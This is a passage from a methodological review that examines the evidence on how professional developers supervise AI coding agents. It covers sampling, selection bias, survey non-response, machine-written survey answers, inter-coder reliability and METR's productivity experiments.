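Under case logic, the next step would be to look for a developer who doesn't fit. Dhanorkar and colleagues happened to interview one, the man who read every line of the Go feature he released, although he didn't know Go well enough to judge the code. So unfamiliarity alone doesn't stop people from reading. A better hypothesis might be that developers skip unfamiliar code unless they are about to release it to others. One well-chosen case can improve an explanation this way, even though counting him as a fourteenth data point would hardly change the interval.

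However, the existing studies can't rely entirely on case logic. Small points out that Jane's 35 interviews would also be weak by this standard, because she did not choose each person based on what she had learned from the previous ones. Researchers who mainly interview whichever qualified contacts are available have the same problem.

### Why *The Work Behind Delegation* stopped at 19

Of the three studies, *The Work Behind Delegation* comes closest to this approach. The researchers checked their draft framework against each of the last 11 sessions, and stopped after 19 participants because the later ones produced no new stages or loops. Readers can follow this reasoning, which they can't do with many claims of saturation.

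The 11 later sessions added no stage. This is good evidence that the framework covers how these developers supervise agents, but weaker evidence that nothing is missing. If those 11 people had been a random sample, up to 24% of developers could still use a stage that the framework lacks. Broad categories also tend to saturate sooner than narrow ones. "Review" includes reading code, running tests and clicking around in the finished program, so a new way of checking would probably fit into it. A list of specific checks might have taken many more sessions to saturate.

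Saturation of the categories also doesn't show how often people use them. Monitor and Wait appear side by side in the framework as two things a developer can do while an agent works. The diagram would be the same whether 95% of developers watched their agents closely or 5% did, and whether a typical developer spent 50 minutes of every hour watching or five. Those differences greatly affect whether people will notice an agent going wrong. The researchers don't offer the framework as an estimate of time spent, so this is a limit on how others can use it, not a mistake in the study.

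The framework may still be useful for studying people unlike the 19 participants it is based on. *Which Cases Do I Need?*, a review that takes up Small's question, distinguishes conceptual generalizability from empirical generalizability. A concept can help explain other settings even if the facts there are different. A researcher studying accountants who use AI agents could ask whether they monitor or wait, and could find a very different balance between the two.

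### Which claims a small study supports

A small sample can show that some experienced developers do something and what reasons they give for it, but it doesn't prove that those reasons cause the behavior. For example, some experienced developers trust an agent's code on unfamiliar work and say they do so because they can't judge it.

Small studies can disprove a universal claim. Three experienced developers who don't read the agent's changes are enough to refute the claim that experienced developers always do, regardless of how the researchers recruited the participants.

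"Professionals do X" doesn't specify a quantity, so readers can take it to mean all professionals, most of them or the typical one, and each of these is a claim about frequency. If it means all, a fifth of the profession could still be exceptions even when all 13 participants do X. If it means most, nine of 13 isn't enough, since the interval includes shares well below half. Even with a random sample, 11 of the 13 would have had to review every change for the whole interval to lie above half. The headline finding by Huang and colleagues, that professional developers don't vibe code, has this form. Their observations support the narrower statement that 13 experienced developers all kept some control over their agents during one session each, and that most of them read every change.

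## Who takes part, and which way does that tilt the findings?

The calculations for small samples assumed that every developer had the same chance of taking part. But a developer takes part only if an invitation reaches her, she meets the researchers' conditions, and she thinks a gift card is worth an hour of her time. If the researchers want to watch her work, she also needs a task she is allowed to show them. Each of these requirements can cause selection bias, which is error that arises when participants differ from the people the claim is about. A bigger sample doesn't reduce this error, because if only enthusiasts answer a survey, even 10,000 responses won't show what other developers think.

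### From 4,141 emails to 99 answers

Huang and colleagues describe each step of the recruitment for their survey. They picked projects on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, such as coding agents, AI models and tools for building AI software. They then looked for people who displayed a public email address and who, within the past year, had contributed to one of these projects, reported a problem with it, copied it or bookmarked it. This gave them 4,141 people to email.

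About 6% of the people the researchers emailed, or 249, responded. Of these, 104 qualified as adults with at least three years of professional experience who had used a coding agent. The researchers later discarded five responses that a language model seemed to have written, which left 99, or 2.4% of the people emailed.

The mailing list was skewed towards developers interested in AI before anyone replied. Bookmarking the page for Claude Code was enough to be included, while a developer who worked only on a bank's private code and had no public email address could not have been. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a likely bias towards people who are positive about AI. They say it was deliberate, because they wanted to learn about strategies and suitable tasks from people who might be having some success. This is a sensible way to study how to use agents well, but they concede that it suits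 their question about feelings less well. The average enjoyment rating of 5.1 out of 6 comes from a group that probably includes few developers who tried an agent for a week and gave up.

The sample was also almost entirely male. Of the 99 respondents, 97 were men, one was a woman and one didn't say. Huang and colleagues call this slightly above the worldwide share of men among developers, citing an industry figure of 91%. But if 9% of developers are not men, a random sample of 98, the number who gave their gender, would have only about a one in a thousand chance of including at most one of them. How the researchers recruited people therefore probably explains the imbalance better than chance does. Nobody knows whether gender affects how people supervise agents, but a sample this skewed may also be unusual in ways the researchers couldn't check.

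### Contacts, colleagues and confidentiality

Participants in the observations and interviews came through social media, personal contacts and referrals instead of a mailing list. Dhanorkar and colleagues hadn't planned for 12 of their 17 interviewees to come from Microsoft, their own employer. Developers at other companies were hesitant because of confidentiality agreements, proprietary work and competition between companies over agents, while Microsoft employees felt more comfortable sharing details with colleagues. Recruiting colleagues therefore has an advantage, since a stranger might have learned less from the same people, or nothing.

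The 12 worked in separate teams on unrelated projects, and Dhanorkar and colleagues report that the five outsiders had similar experiences. But five people are weak evidence. Even if they had been a random sample of developers elsewhere, up to 45% of those developers could work quite differently without any of them appearing in the sample.

Most interviewees worked for technology companies with generous usage limits and early access to new features, so cost had little influence on how they supervised agents. This is unusual, since only 9% of respondents in the survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* said that costs and usage limits didn't affect their use of agents. A developer whose employer pays can let an agent finish, throw away a bad result and start again, while a freelancer on a small budget has more reason to watch the agent and stop it early. This may be part of the reason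 the interviewees rarely monitored agents in real time. But the freelancer may also be less willing to pay for a second agent to check the first one's work, so tight budgets could improve oversight in one respect and weaken it in another.

The interviewees' employer may also have affected what they said about particular products. Fifteen of the 17 used GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft owns. Employees might be less critical of their company's product when talking to a colleague, although the interviews contain many complaints about agents in general.

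### Tasks that developers can show

Unlike interviews, observation requires participants to have a task they can carry out in front of a researcher. Huang and colleagues observed 13 people, five of whom showed production work, but confidentiality made others hard to recruit, and the most sensitive projects are probably the hardest to show. About half of the respondents in *From Delegation to Action Approval* worked with proprietary or confidential code, and about a third worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. Observers are least likely to see these projects, where good oversight matters most.

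The task also has to suit a session of 40 or 45 minutes. Participants didn't have to finish, but someone choosing what to demonstrate will probably avoid work that leaves both people waiting for the agent. Dhanorkar and colleagues, who didn't need a demonstration, heard about much longer runs. Agents usually worked for less than a minute or so on production software, but one interviewee let them run for 20 to 25 minutes on prototypes, and another for 15 to 20. Two of those runs would have filled an observation session. Huang and colleagues counted a median of 1.8 steps per prompt and a mean of 2.1, low numbers that could partly reflect the kind of work people choose to demonstrate.

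Researchers can avoid the problem by supplying the task themselves. Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, gave ten experienced developers the same unfamiliar web application and up to two hours and 15 minutes to work on it. Nobody had to reveal an employer's code, and everyone faced the same difficulties, so the researchers could compare how well participants did. One developer passed most of the tests but couldn't explain the solution, while another passed few tests but explained it well. The drawback is that nobody's job depended on the code and nobody knew it beforehand. Huang and colleagues saw developers read less when the work was unfamiliar, so a study that gives everyone an unfamiliar project may underestimate how closely they read their own.

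### What the people who didn't answer could change

Worst-case bounds show how much researchers can learn from a survey about everyone they contacted, without assuming that the people who replied resemble the rest. If researchers analyse responses from a share r of the people they contacted, and a share p of those respondents hold some view, the share of all contacted people who hold it lies between rp and rp + (1 − r). The lower bound assumes that nobody else holds the view, and the upper bound assumes that everyone else does.

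None of the 99 respondents said that agents could replace human judgment. But they made up only 2.4% of the 4,141 people on the list, so the share of the whole list who think agents could do so may be anywhere from 0% to 97.6%. The bounds on the other findings are equally wide. For example, 50 respondents mentioned driving the software's design themselves, so the share of the whole list who do this could be anywhere from 1.2% to 98.8%.

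Those figures are a little unfair, because many people on the list would not have qualified. If the people who didn't respond qualified as often as those who did, about 1,730 of the 4,141 were eligible, and the researchers analysed 5.7% of them. The upper bound on the share of eligible developers who think agents could replace human judgment then falls only slightly, from 97.6% to 94.3%.

The worst case is also very unlikely, because it requires every silent person to disagree with every respondent. A more useful question is how strong the selection would have to be to mislead us. Suppose that a fifth of eligible developers believe agents could replace human judgment, and that these believers are half as likely as others to answer the survey. One respondent in nine would then be a believer, and the chance of finding none among 99 would be less than one in 100,000. If the survey had asked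 all 99 respondents about this, selection this strong couldn't explain the absence of believers. But only 12 respondents addressed it, and the chance that 12 include no believer is 24% under the same assumptions, so selection is a plausible explanation.

A low response rate causes no error if the decision to respond is unrelated to the answer. The error equals the difference between respondents and non-respondents, multiplied by the share who didn't respond. At 97.6% non-response, the error is almost as large as the difference itself. For example, if 50% of respondents direct the design but only 30% of non-respondents do, the true figure is about 30%.

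Most studies report even less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey about AI-written code changes, recruited participants through emails and LinkedIn posts. Its researchers couldn't tell how many people had seen the invitation, and they warn that participants may differ from others in workload, employer policy, exposure to AI or strength of opinion. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) has the same gap, despite its 239 respondents from 31 countries. By contrast, *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 24 of 175 qualified candidates on Prolific responded to its survey and that it kept 22 of those responses.

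| Study | People contacted | Responses | Analysed | Analysed as share of contacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, survey | 4,141 | 249 | 99 | 2.4% |
| *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, survey | 175 | 24 | 22 | 12.6% |
| *From Delegation to Action Approval* | Unknown | 583 | 203 | Unknown |
| *Plausible Is Not Enough* | Unknown | Not given here | 239 | Unknown |
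| Huang and colleagues, observations | Unknown | Unknown | 13 | Unknown |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues | Unknown | Unknown | 17 | Unknown |

Even the 12.6% response rate in the second row leaves worst-case bounds 87 percentage points apart. Nobody can calculate bounds for the interviews and observations, because the researchers don't report how many people ignored a post or turned down a request.

### Developers who won't work without AI

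Researchers rarely find out why people don't take part in a study. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated this after selection effects badly disrupted one of its experiments (METR, 2026). It had earlier found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In August 2025, it began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. As before, developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

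Many developers in METR's study no longer wanted to work without AI. More of them declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those METR surveyed said they were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take him two hours with AI and 20 without. Some were also less likely to finish tasks METR assigned them to do without AI, and one finished none of these. Pay had fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which METR thinks contributed, though it considers higher expectations of AI the main cause.

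Withholding tasks from the experiment can distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. The average saving is 26%. If she withholds those two because she would hate to do them by hand, the experiment can measure only the 10% saving, however carefully METR randomises the rest.

METR estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR believes the true savings were probably larger, because selection removed the people and tasks with the most to gain. It adds that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that the missing people include the most active adopters of AI.

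The three main studies used interviews, which don't require anyone to give up AI, so they avoid this deterrent. If anything, they favor people who like agents. Someone who uses agents all day could refuse METR's experiment but happily spend an hour telling an interviewer about them, while a developer who dislikes agents would have little reason to volunteer for an interview and might not qualify. Comparing METR's results with the interviews therefore means comparing groups that differ in their enthusiasm for AI.

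When developers choose which tasks to show in a qualitative study, their choice depends on what they expect the agent to do well, as it did when developers chose which tasks to submit to METR. Huang and colleagues limited this selection effect in their survey by asking respondents about the last time they had used an agent. Researchers observing developers could ask each participant which tasks they had considered showing but rejected, much as METR asked about withheld tasks.

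Pay may also affect who takes part. Huang and colleagues gave each observed participant a $100 gift card for about 75 minutes, or about $80 an hour, and Dhanorkar and colleagues gave $40 for an hour. Both rates are well below the $150 an hour that METR originally paid. The comparison isn't exact, because talking about one's work is more pleasant than doing it without AI, but the busiest developers probably have the least reason to take part at these rates.

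Who is in a sample can affect the results even when everyone reads the same question. In a May survey about how much AI had increased the value of people's work, METR (2026) found that its own staff reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. METR suspects its staff had in mind earlier findings that developers overestimate the benefits of AI.

### Fake respondents and machine-written answers

Online surveys also attract people who want the payment without doing the work, and they can now have a language model fill in the questionnaire. *From Delegation to Action Approval* offered $6 for a valid response. It received 583 submissions, 492 through social media posts and referrals and 91 through Prolific, and kept 203.

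The researchers first removed 122 submissions. Of these, 38 were incomplete, 43 were duplicates, 27 failed an attention check (a question with an obvious correct answer, such as an instruction to tick a particular box), and five identified themselves as bots or language models. The remaining nine included test runs and submissions from people who didn't qualify.

They then checked completion times, which formed a fast group and a slow group among the submissions from social media and referrals. In a statistical model with two overlapping distributions, a response of 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group. The researchers removed everything under 13 minutes, which eliminated 251 submissions, more than the final sample contains. They then inspected 38 suspicious responses by hand and removed seven, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:",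 which looks like the opening of a chatbot's reply.

This screening is careful, but its time limit could remove an honest developer who reads quickly and finishes in 12 minutes, or keep a dishonest one who lets a machine-written response sit for 14. The researchers acknowledge both possibilities. To check whether the limit had distorted the results, they repeated the main analyses separately for the two groups of respondents. The estimates had the same direction in both groups, and none differed significantly between them. Because the limit had removed nobody from the Prolific group, this agreement suggests that the limit didn't create the findings. Both groups could still contain similar machine-written answers.

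Fake answers distort estimates of rare behavior the most. If 2% of developers have a dangerous habit, and a tenth of respondents are fakes who tick "yes" half the time, about 7% of respondents will appear to have it. In open-ended questions, fakes could instead make the profession seem more unanimous than it is, because a language model asked for a developer's opinion will probably produce a conventional one, such as that agents are useful but need human supervision.

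Huang and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. They discarded five survey responses that closely resembled each other and the answers that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, gave to the same questions. They noticed the problem only after finishing their analysis. Each of the five respondents had used a personal link sent to a particular email address, so a controlled mailing list didn't prevent it. A respondent who had told the model to write in a distinctive style might have escaped notice.

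Participants are easier to verify in small studies, because 45 minutes of programming on a shared screen is much harder to fake than a questionnaire. Huang and colleagues also checked the work history of all 13 observed participants online, mostly on LinkedIn, and Dhanorkar and colleagues excluded one person whose answers to the opening questions suggested they didn't fit the study. For the 99 survey respondents, Huang and colleagues had to rely on self-reported experience, though they kept the three-year requirement secret so that nobody could exaggerate to meet it.

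### The direction of the bias, claim by claim

A biased sample can still support a conclusion if the bias works against that conclusion. For example, if even keen users of coding agents refuse to let the agents work entirely alone, less keen developers should refuse at least as often.

Huang and colleagues recruited enthusiasts, who should be more willing than other professionals to give up control. *From Delegation to Action Approval* cites some evidence for this from a survey of 448 Microsoft developers, in which people with more AI experience and a greater tolerance for risk would accept more autonomy from AI. This bias in recruitment should strengthen the finding that participants kept control.

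However, the researchers also selected for experience. Professionals know what can go wrong, and their colleagues and customers will complain if it does. A hobbyist who is just as enthusiastic has less to lose and may not be able to read the code. The finding therefore extends quite well to reluctant professionals but not to enthusiastic beginners.

The table gives estimates of how the two kinds of selection shift some of the main findings from what a study of all coding agent users would show. The estimates are judgments based on who took part, and nobody has measured these effects.

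| Finding | Effect of choosing keen users | Effect of choosing experienced professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Developers refuse to give agents full autonomy | Probably understates it | Probably overstates it |
| Developers enjoy working with agents | Overstates it | Unclear |
| Developers plan carefully before the agent starts | Probably overstates it | Probably overstates it |
| Developers read every change | Probably understates it | Overstates it |
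| Developers find agents' code hard to review | Probably understates it | Depends on the work |

Careful planning and refusing autonomy both count as control, but they are different behaviors. A developer who distrusts agents won't let them run freely, but she may not bother to learn the settings, maintain a file of instructions or refine a plan over several rounds. The distinction matters more as employers push reluctant staff to use agents. One respondent in *From Delegation to Action Approval* complained that the AI made more work than it saved and that "we are very pressured to use it". Such a person might read every line out of distrust or approve whatever the agent produces out of resentment, and a study of volunteers who like the tools is little help in predicting which.

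Selection could also bias the claim about reading every change, in either direction. Keen users may trust agents more and so read less, but people who hardly check anything may not want a researcher to watch them. Nobody knows which effect is stronger.

Selection can also distort claims about how two things are related. If almost everyone in a sample trusts agents, researchers have few people who don't to compare them with, so a real connection between trusting agents and reading less of the code agents write may look weak or disappear. Selection can also create a false connection. If developers volunteer either because they love agents or because they are proud of how carefully they review code, the volunteers who don't love agents will mostly be careful reviewers. Enthusiasm will then seem to go with carelessness, even if the two are unrelated among developers overall.

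Studies that follow people over time have a similar problem when the participants change. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *How Developer Personality Shapes the Use of AI Coding Assistants*, surveyed 29 developers at three companies and received 11 responses to a follow-up about a year later. Agreeable people reported worse experiences with AI at work in the first survey and better ones in the second. Their experiences may have changed, but with so few responses the reversal could also be due to who answered the second time, or to chance.

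### Would beginners do worse?

Dhanorkar and colleagues argue that oversight is harder for people who understand agents less well. If they are right, interviews with experts give a rough minimum for how hard it is for users in general.

The argument is convincing when the difficulty is noticing that code is wrong. The interviewees trusted agents most when they lacked the knowledge to judge the result, and beginners nearly always lack it. Huang and colleagues cite a study of recorded vibe coding sessions in which people who weren't professional programmers struggled to fix errors. One pasted 31 error messages in a row back to the agent. Huang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which advanced students gave an agent more context than beginners did and worked with the code more.

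This argument is less convincing for challenges that come from the work itself. Some difficulties described in the interviews arose because the software was large and old, with many connected parts, or because colleagues relied on the developer to know how every line worked. A student building a small website has neither problem, so her job may be easier even if she is worse at oversight than a Microsoft engineer.

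Beginners may also report fewer difficulties even if they miss more errors, because reviewing code is tiring only for people who try to do it. If beginners told researchers that oversight was easy, the researchers might conclude that the argument had failed, when the beginners had simply not noticed the errors.

Programming experience also differs from experience with agents. Two of the 17 interviewees had only one to three years of programming experience. One of them, a technical program manager, was the one who had learned from a "hodgepodge" of a project not to leave an agent alone. He later developed one of the most elaborate routines in the study, settling the requirements, the technical design and a full list of tasks before the agent writes any code. He is a single case and may have years of relevant experience outside programming, but his example is a reason to doubt that supervision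 simply improves with years spent writing code.

The argument weakens further when Dhanorkar and colleagues extend it to other professions. An accountant who uses an agent to prepare accounts may know little about how agents work, but she knows what the accounts should look like. In that respect, she is more like a developer working on familiar code than a beginner. Whether she would catch more errors than a developer depends on whether knowledge of agents or knowledge of the work matters more. Interviews with developers can't show which, because almost all of the participants had both.

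## How much of a finding comes from the researchers' questions and coding?

Even with a representative group of developers, a study's findings would depend on what the researchers asked and how they labelled the answers. For example, they have to decide whether skimming a diff counts as reviewing it, and how many mixed opinions make a task "controversial". Papers often don't describe the alternatives to these decisions.

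### "Validate all agentic outputs"

Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that experienced developers "validate all agentic outputs", but only nine of the 13 people they observed reviewed every change. Of the other four, three did not necessarily read the code, and one had no agent-written code to check. The researchers acknowledge in their conclusion that developers may not always read the code, which is a weaker claim than the one in the introduction.

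The introduction is defensible if "validate" includes running the program to see if it works, because the three who didn't necessarily read the code closely watched what the program did. But reading code and running it catch different mistakes. In the online shop, entering two discount codes would show whether the total is right, but probably not that the agent's fix also writes customers' card numbers to a log file.

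The count of nine is also less certain than it looks. A table in the paper gives examples of how each participant checked the agent's work. For three of the nine, the examples include reading code or diffs. Two others checked a plan line by line, and the remaining four tested the program, watched its progress or relied on automatic checks. Elsewhere, the paper names three of the other six as having read the code to check it. The last three may well have read every change too, since the table only gives examples. If they didn't, the count would fall from nine of 12 to six.

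The word "control" is a bigger problem because it covers very different behavior. The paper reports that all 13 participants controlled the implementation "at some level", which could mean reading every change, refusing a software package or writing the code oneself. Suppose a developer asks for a login page, opens it, tells the agent that the button doesn't work and accepts the next version without reading the code. He has stated a requirement and checked the result, so he arguably had control at some level. But he also fits a description of vibe coding that the paper quotes, in which people "don't read the diffs anymore".

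A participant would have counted against the broad claim only by giving the agent almost no direction and ignoring what it produced. Hardly anyone would do that in a session that required them to bring a real task and explain their work aloud. The narrower claim, that professionals read everything the agent writes, was easy to disprove and turned out to be false. A fairer test would define vibe coding in advance, for instance as accepting most changes without opening the diff and being unable to explain the code afterwards. Under that definition, the three participants who didn't necessarily read the code might or might not have counted as vibe coders.

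Qiao and colleagues recorded four activities separately: reviewing the agent's changes, watching it run, trying the application and running tests. They chose not to add these into one total, so a reader who thinks only some of them count as oversight can use the relevant figures.

### Questions that invite certain answers

Dhanorkar and colleagues organised most of their interview guide around what happens before an agent starts, while it runs and after it stops. The four forms of oversight they identify follow the same order. The researchers acknowledge that their questions shaped this structure, and they call it a useful organising device, not an exact representation.

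The interview questions matter for the researchers' argument that oversight begins before the agent does anything. They asked several questions about preparation, so participants were bound to talk about it. Some of the questions also contain assumptions. If an interviewer asks which risks a developer considers before starting an agent, few developers will reply that they consider none. However, participants distinguished planning from monitoring by when each happened even without prompting, which suggests that the researchers didn't entirely invent the order.

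The finding that developers seldom monitor agents in real time deserves more confidence than one that the interview questions encouraged. The same guide contained four questions about what developers do while an agent runs, including how they intervene, yet the interviewees described little monitoring.

Huang and colleagues did not ask survey respondents whether they read the agent's code. The closest question was how often they felt they had to modify or change it, and the average answer was about half the time. Someone who never looks at code but keeps telling the agent to fix things could reasonably answer "often", so the average is weak evidence of how much code respondents read.

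Wording may also have influenced what respondents said they cared about. In the observations, the researchers asked participants about their goals and priorities when using agents. Nine of the 13 valued speed, and six valued software qualities such as correctness or readability. The survey first asked people to name three things they care about in software development generally, and then which of these had mattered most when they used agents. Of the 99 respondents, 67 mentioned software qualities and only 35 mentioned speed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the first question was potentially leading, but they included it because they feared that everyone would otherwise just say they wanted the right code. The two groups differed in other ways, and 13 people is very few, but the questions may explain part of the reversal. Huang and colleagues rely partly on these answers when they argue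 that professionals keep control because they insist on quality.

*The Work Behind Delegation* acknowledges that showing participants Sheridan's model before they drew their own may have anchored the drawings, although nobody had to follow it. At least one participant explained their work in the model's terms, saying that "the planning itself was the teaching". The final framework keeps three of Sheridan's stage names (Plan, Teach and Monitor).

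Anchoring would pull participants towards Sheridan's model, so the new stages, such as Wait and Manual Fix, are better supported than the ones that resemble his. The researchers suggest that future studies leave the model out. Showing it to a random half of the participants would be more informative, because comparing the two sets of drawings would reveal how much the model influenced them.

### When is a task "suitable" for an agent?

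Huang and colleagues sorted tasks by how many survey respondents described agents as suitable or unsuitable for them. A task was "maybe suitable" if the ratio of suitable to unsuitable responses was at least 2.5 to 1, "maybe unsuitable" if it was 1 to 2.5 or lower, and "controversial" in between. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and the table shows how some labels would change under a looser or stricter one.

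| Task | Suitable : unsuitable | Threshold of 2 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 (used in the paper) | 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 : 1 | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable |
| Setting up a new project | 10 : 4 | Suitable | Suitable | Controversial |
| Brainstorming | 11 : 5 | Suitable | Controversial | Controversial |
| Planning a single feature | 6 : 3 | Suitable | Controversial | Controversial |
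| High-level planning | 13 : 23 | Controversial | Controversial | Controversial |
| Security-critical code | 2 : 5 | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Controversial |
| Work requiring business knowledge | 2 : 15 | Unsuitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |

The most lopsided results don't depend on the threshold, but results near it can change with a single answer. If one of the ten people who found agents suitable for setting up a project had said the opposite, the ratio would have been 9 to 5 and the task would have counted as controversial. Huang and colleagues report the counts, so readers can apply their own threshold.

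The counts also depend on what the researchers treated as a judgment of suitability. Two survey questions asked which tasks people *prefer* to do with or without agents. A developer may prefer to design software herself because she enjoys it, even if an agent would do it well. One respondent preferred not to use agents for high-level planning but used them for it anyway.

The statement that agents can't replace human judgment has a similar origin. No survey question covered it. The 12 respondents whom Huang and colleagues counted under this heading wrote that a person should stay involved or that human expertise matters. Someone could value human expertise today and still expect agents to replace it in two years.

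### Would another coder agree?

Two researchers coding the same recording might label it differently. Researchers commonly address this either by discussing their labels until they agree, which is called consensus coding, or by labeling the same material independently and reporting how often their labels match.

The simplest measure is the percentage of matching labels, but this can mislead when a behavior is rare. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

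α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each watch 20 clips and record whether the developer approved a command without reading it. Both say yes for one clip and no for 17, and they disagree about two. They agree on 90% of the clips, so the observed disagreement is 0.10. Of their 40 labels, four are yes and 36 are no, so the chance that two labels drawn at random differ is 2 × 4 × 36 ÷ (40 × 39), or about 0.185. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.185, or about 0.46.

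If both coders had said yes for nine clips and no for nine, again disagreeing about two, they would still agree 90% of the time, but alpha would be about 0.80. In the first case, most of the agreement comes from clips in which neither coder saw an unread approval. They agree on only one of the three clips in which either saw one, and these rare clips are often the important ones for research on oversight.

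Huang and colleagues used consensus coding. Two researchers coded the first two sessions, then split the rest evenly and met regularly to settle the codes. They say they didn't calculate a reliability figure because they had so much material. This isn't a strong reason, since researchers can double-code a sample. Qiao and colleagues, for example, had two people independently code 20% of their video, reached an alpha of 0.80 and then divided the rest.

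Consensus helps because a colleague may notice something the first coder missed. But a paper that reports only the final agreement doesn't show how often the coders disagreed or what about. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe two of their disagreements in a footnote. One was whether to treat setting limits in advance and planning alongside the agent as one form of oversight, which would have left three forms instead of four. The other was whether developers' shortcuts for reviewing code were risky or a way of coping. After returning to the data, they settled on "imperfect-yet-necessary". The footnote is more useful than an alpha would have been for judging whether oversight is failing, because it shows that two people who knew the data well could at first disagree about whether the interviews showed a problem or a sensible adaptation.

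High agreement between coders doesn't make a finding true. *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement* (2020), a guide to Krippendorff's alpha, treats reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient. If both coders assume that a developer who opens a diff has read it, they will agree even when the developer hasn't read it.

### Language models as coders

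Researchers now use language models for some of this work. Huang and colleagues first tried to code the survey for task suitability with a small OpenAI model, but found that accurate coding would require a separately designed prompt for each code. One researcher instead coded by hand and used AI only to look for labels he had missed, a check that would not remove labels he had applied by mistake. They also used a model to retrieve quotations to help refine the codes. Such a model may retrieve plain statements of an idea more often than ambivalent ones, though 99 short surveys are fairly easy for researchers to reread.

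Qiao and colleagues relied on models much more. Three models from different companies each coded 380 developers' prompts. The researchers refined the definitions after examining 179 disputed labels for the seven codes with the lowest agreement, then had new sessions of the models recode all the prompts. Every code reached an alpha of at least 0.80, with an average of 0.90. However, the researchers measured agreement on the same prompts they had used to refine the definitions, and they say that testing reliability beyond this sample requires independent data. Models trained on similar text may share misreadings, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence that the labels are correct than agreement between people with different backgrounds.

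*The Work Behind Delegation* used a model to help choose which Reddit discussions the researchers read. The researchers removed unsuitable posts, which left 11,471, and the model marked 5,041 of these as relevant. It then searched the full threads for passages that matched any of the seven stages in the study's framework and found at least one in 4,390 threads. The researchers took the threads with the most matches and checked them manually, which left 102.

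This procedure finds rich descriptions of supervision efficiently, but it is a poor test of the framework. The researchers were less likely to see threads about practices outside the seven stages or about people who barely supervise. Ranking by the number of matches also favors long discussions, and the final threads averaged 127 comments. When the researchers marked passages in the first 30 threads, they could see the model's labels, which may have anchored them as Sheridan's diagram may have anchored participants. However, they corrected labels they disagreed with and developed the codes for developers' difficulties and strategies themselves. The Reddit analysis can therefore illustrate how supervision works within the seven stages, but it can't show that those stages cover all supervision.

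### The case for interpretation

Many qualitative researchers reject the idea that a second coder should reach the same result. Reflexive thematic analysis, which Braun and Clarke advocate, treats the researcher's perspective as a resource for understanding the data. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students who rely on AI, takes this position and says that a second analyst would produce a different account of the same interviews, "and not necessarily a better or worse one". The study had one coder and reports no agreement figure. *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026) quotes the even stronger view that reliability measures make no sense for many qualitative methods and may do harm.

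Coding that relies on the researchers' judgment can still be held to standards. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* applies Braun and Clarke's criteria, which require researchers to check transcripts against the recordings, go through every interview repeatedly instead of building a theme from a few vivid examples, and support each claim with extracts. A researcher who has used coding agents for years may also notice an evasive answer that a coder following fixed definitions would miss.

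Researchers often mix the two approaches. According to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), Braun and Clarke's own review found that people who use their method often seek agreement between coders, or write that themes "emerged", as if the researcher had played no part. *The Work Behind Delegation* follows Braun and Clarke in its Reddit analysis, but three researchers compared their codes, merged similar ones and discussed differences to produce a shared codebook. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports agreement of 0.70 on a related statistic, but its researchers did not use it as a strict measure of reliability.

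The interpretive reply is convincing for claims about meaning, such as what developers want when they talk about staying in control, because two analysts could give different and equally useful answers. It is much less convincing for counts. If one analyst finds that nine developers read every change and another finds six, either at least one is wrong or they are using different definitions, and readers need to know which. Researchers who report counts should therefore show that someone else could reproduce them.

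### What readers could check

A shared codebook would let readers see how the researchers defined each code, for example whether "reviewed every change" includes skimming. Transcripts would show whether a developer raised a point herself or only agreed with the interviewer, and whether the published quotations are typical. With recordings, another team could apply a stricter definition of control to the same 13 sessions.

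Researchers often can't share their full data. The recordings may show an employer's private code, and Dhanorkar and colleagues promised their interviewees confidentiality. But researchers could publish a table with one row per participant, listing each code they applied and a sentence explaining why, without revealing any source code or names. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses a codebook to score research papers, and its coders must give a short justification for every score. Nine such sentences would be enough to explain what "reviewed" meant in each of Huang and colleagues' observations.

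## Do developers do what they say they do?

Researchers can code an interview transcript perfectly and still get a wrong picture of how developers work, because developers may be wrong about it. Checking a developer's account requires a record of the same work, and few researchers have collected both. The best-known comparison is about speed rather than oversight, but it shows which kinds of self-report are inaccurate.

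### Feeling faster while working more slowly

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR experiment in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers first forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then chose at random which tasks they could use AI on. When developers could use AI, they usually chose Cursor with a Claude model. They recorded their screens and wrote down how long they had spent on each task.

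Beforehand, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had shortened them by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

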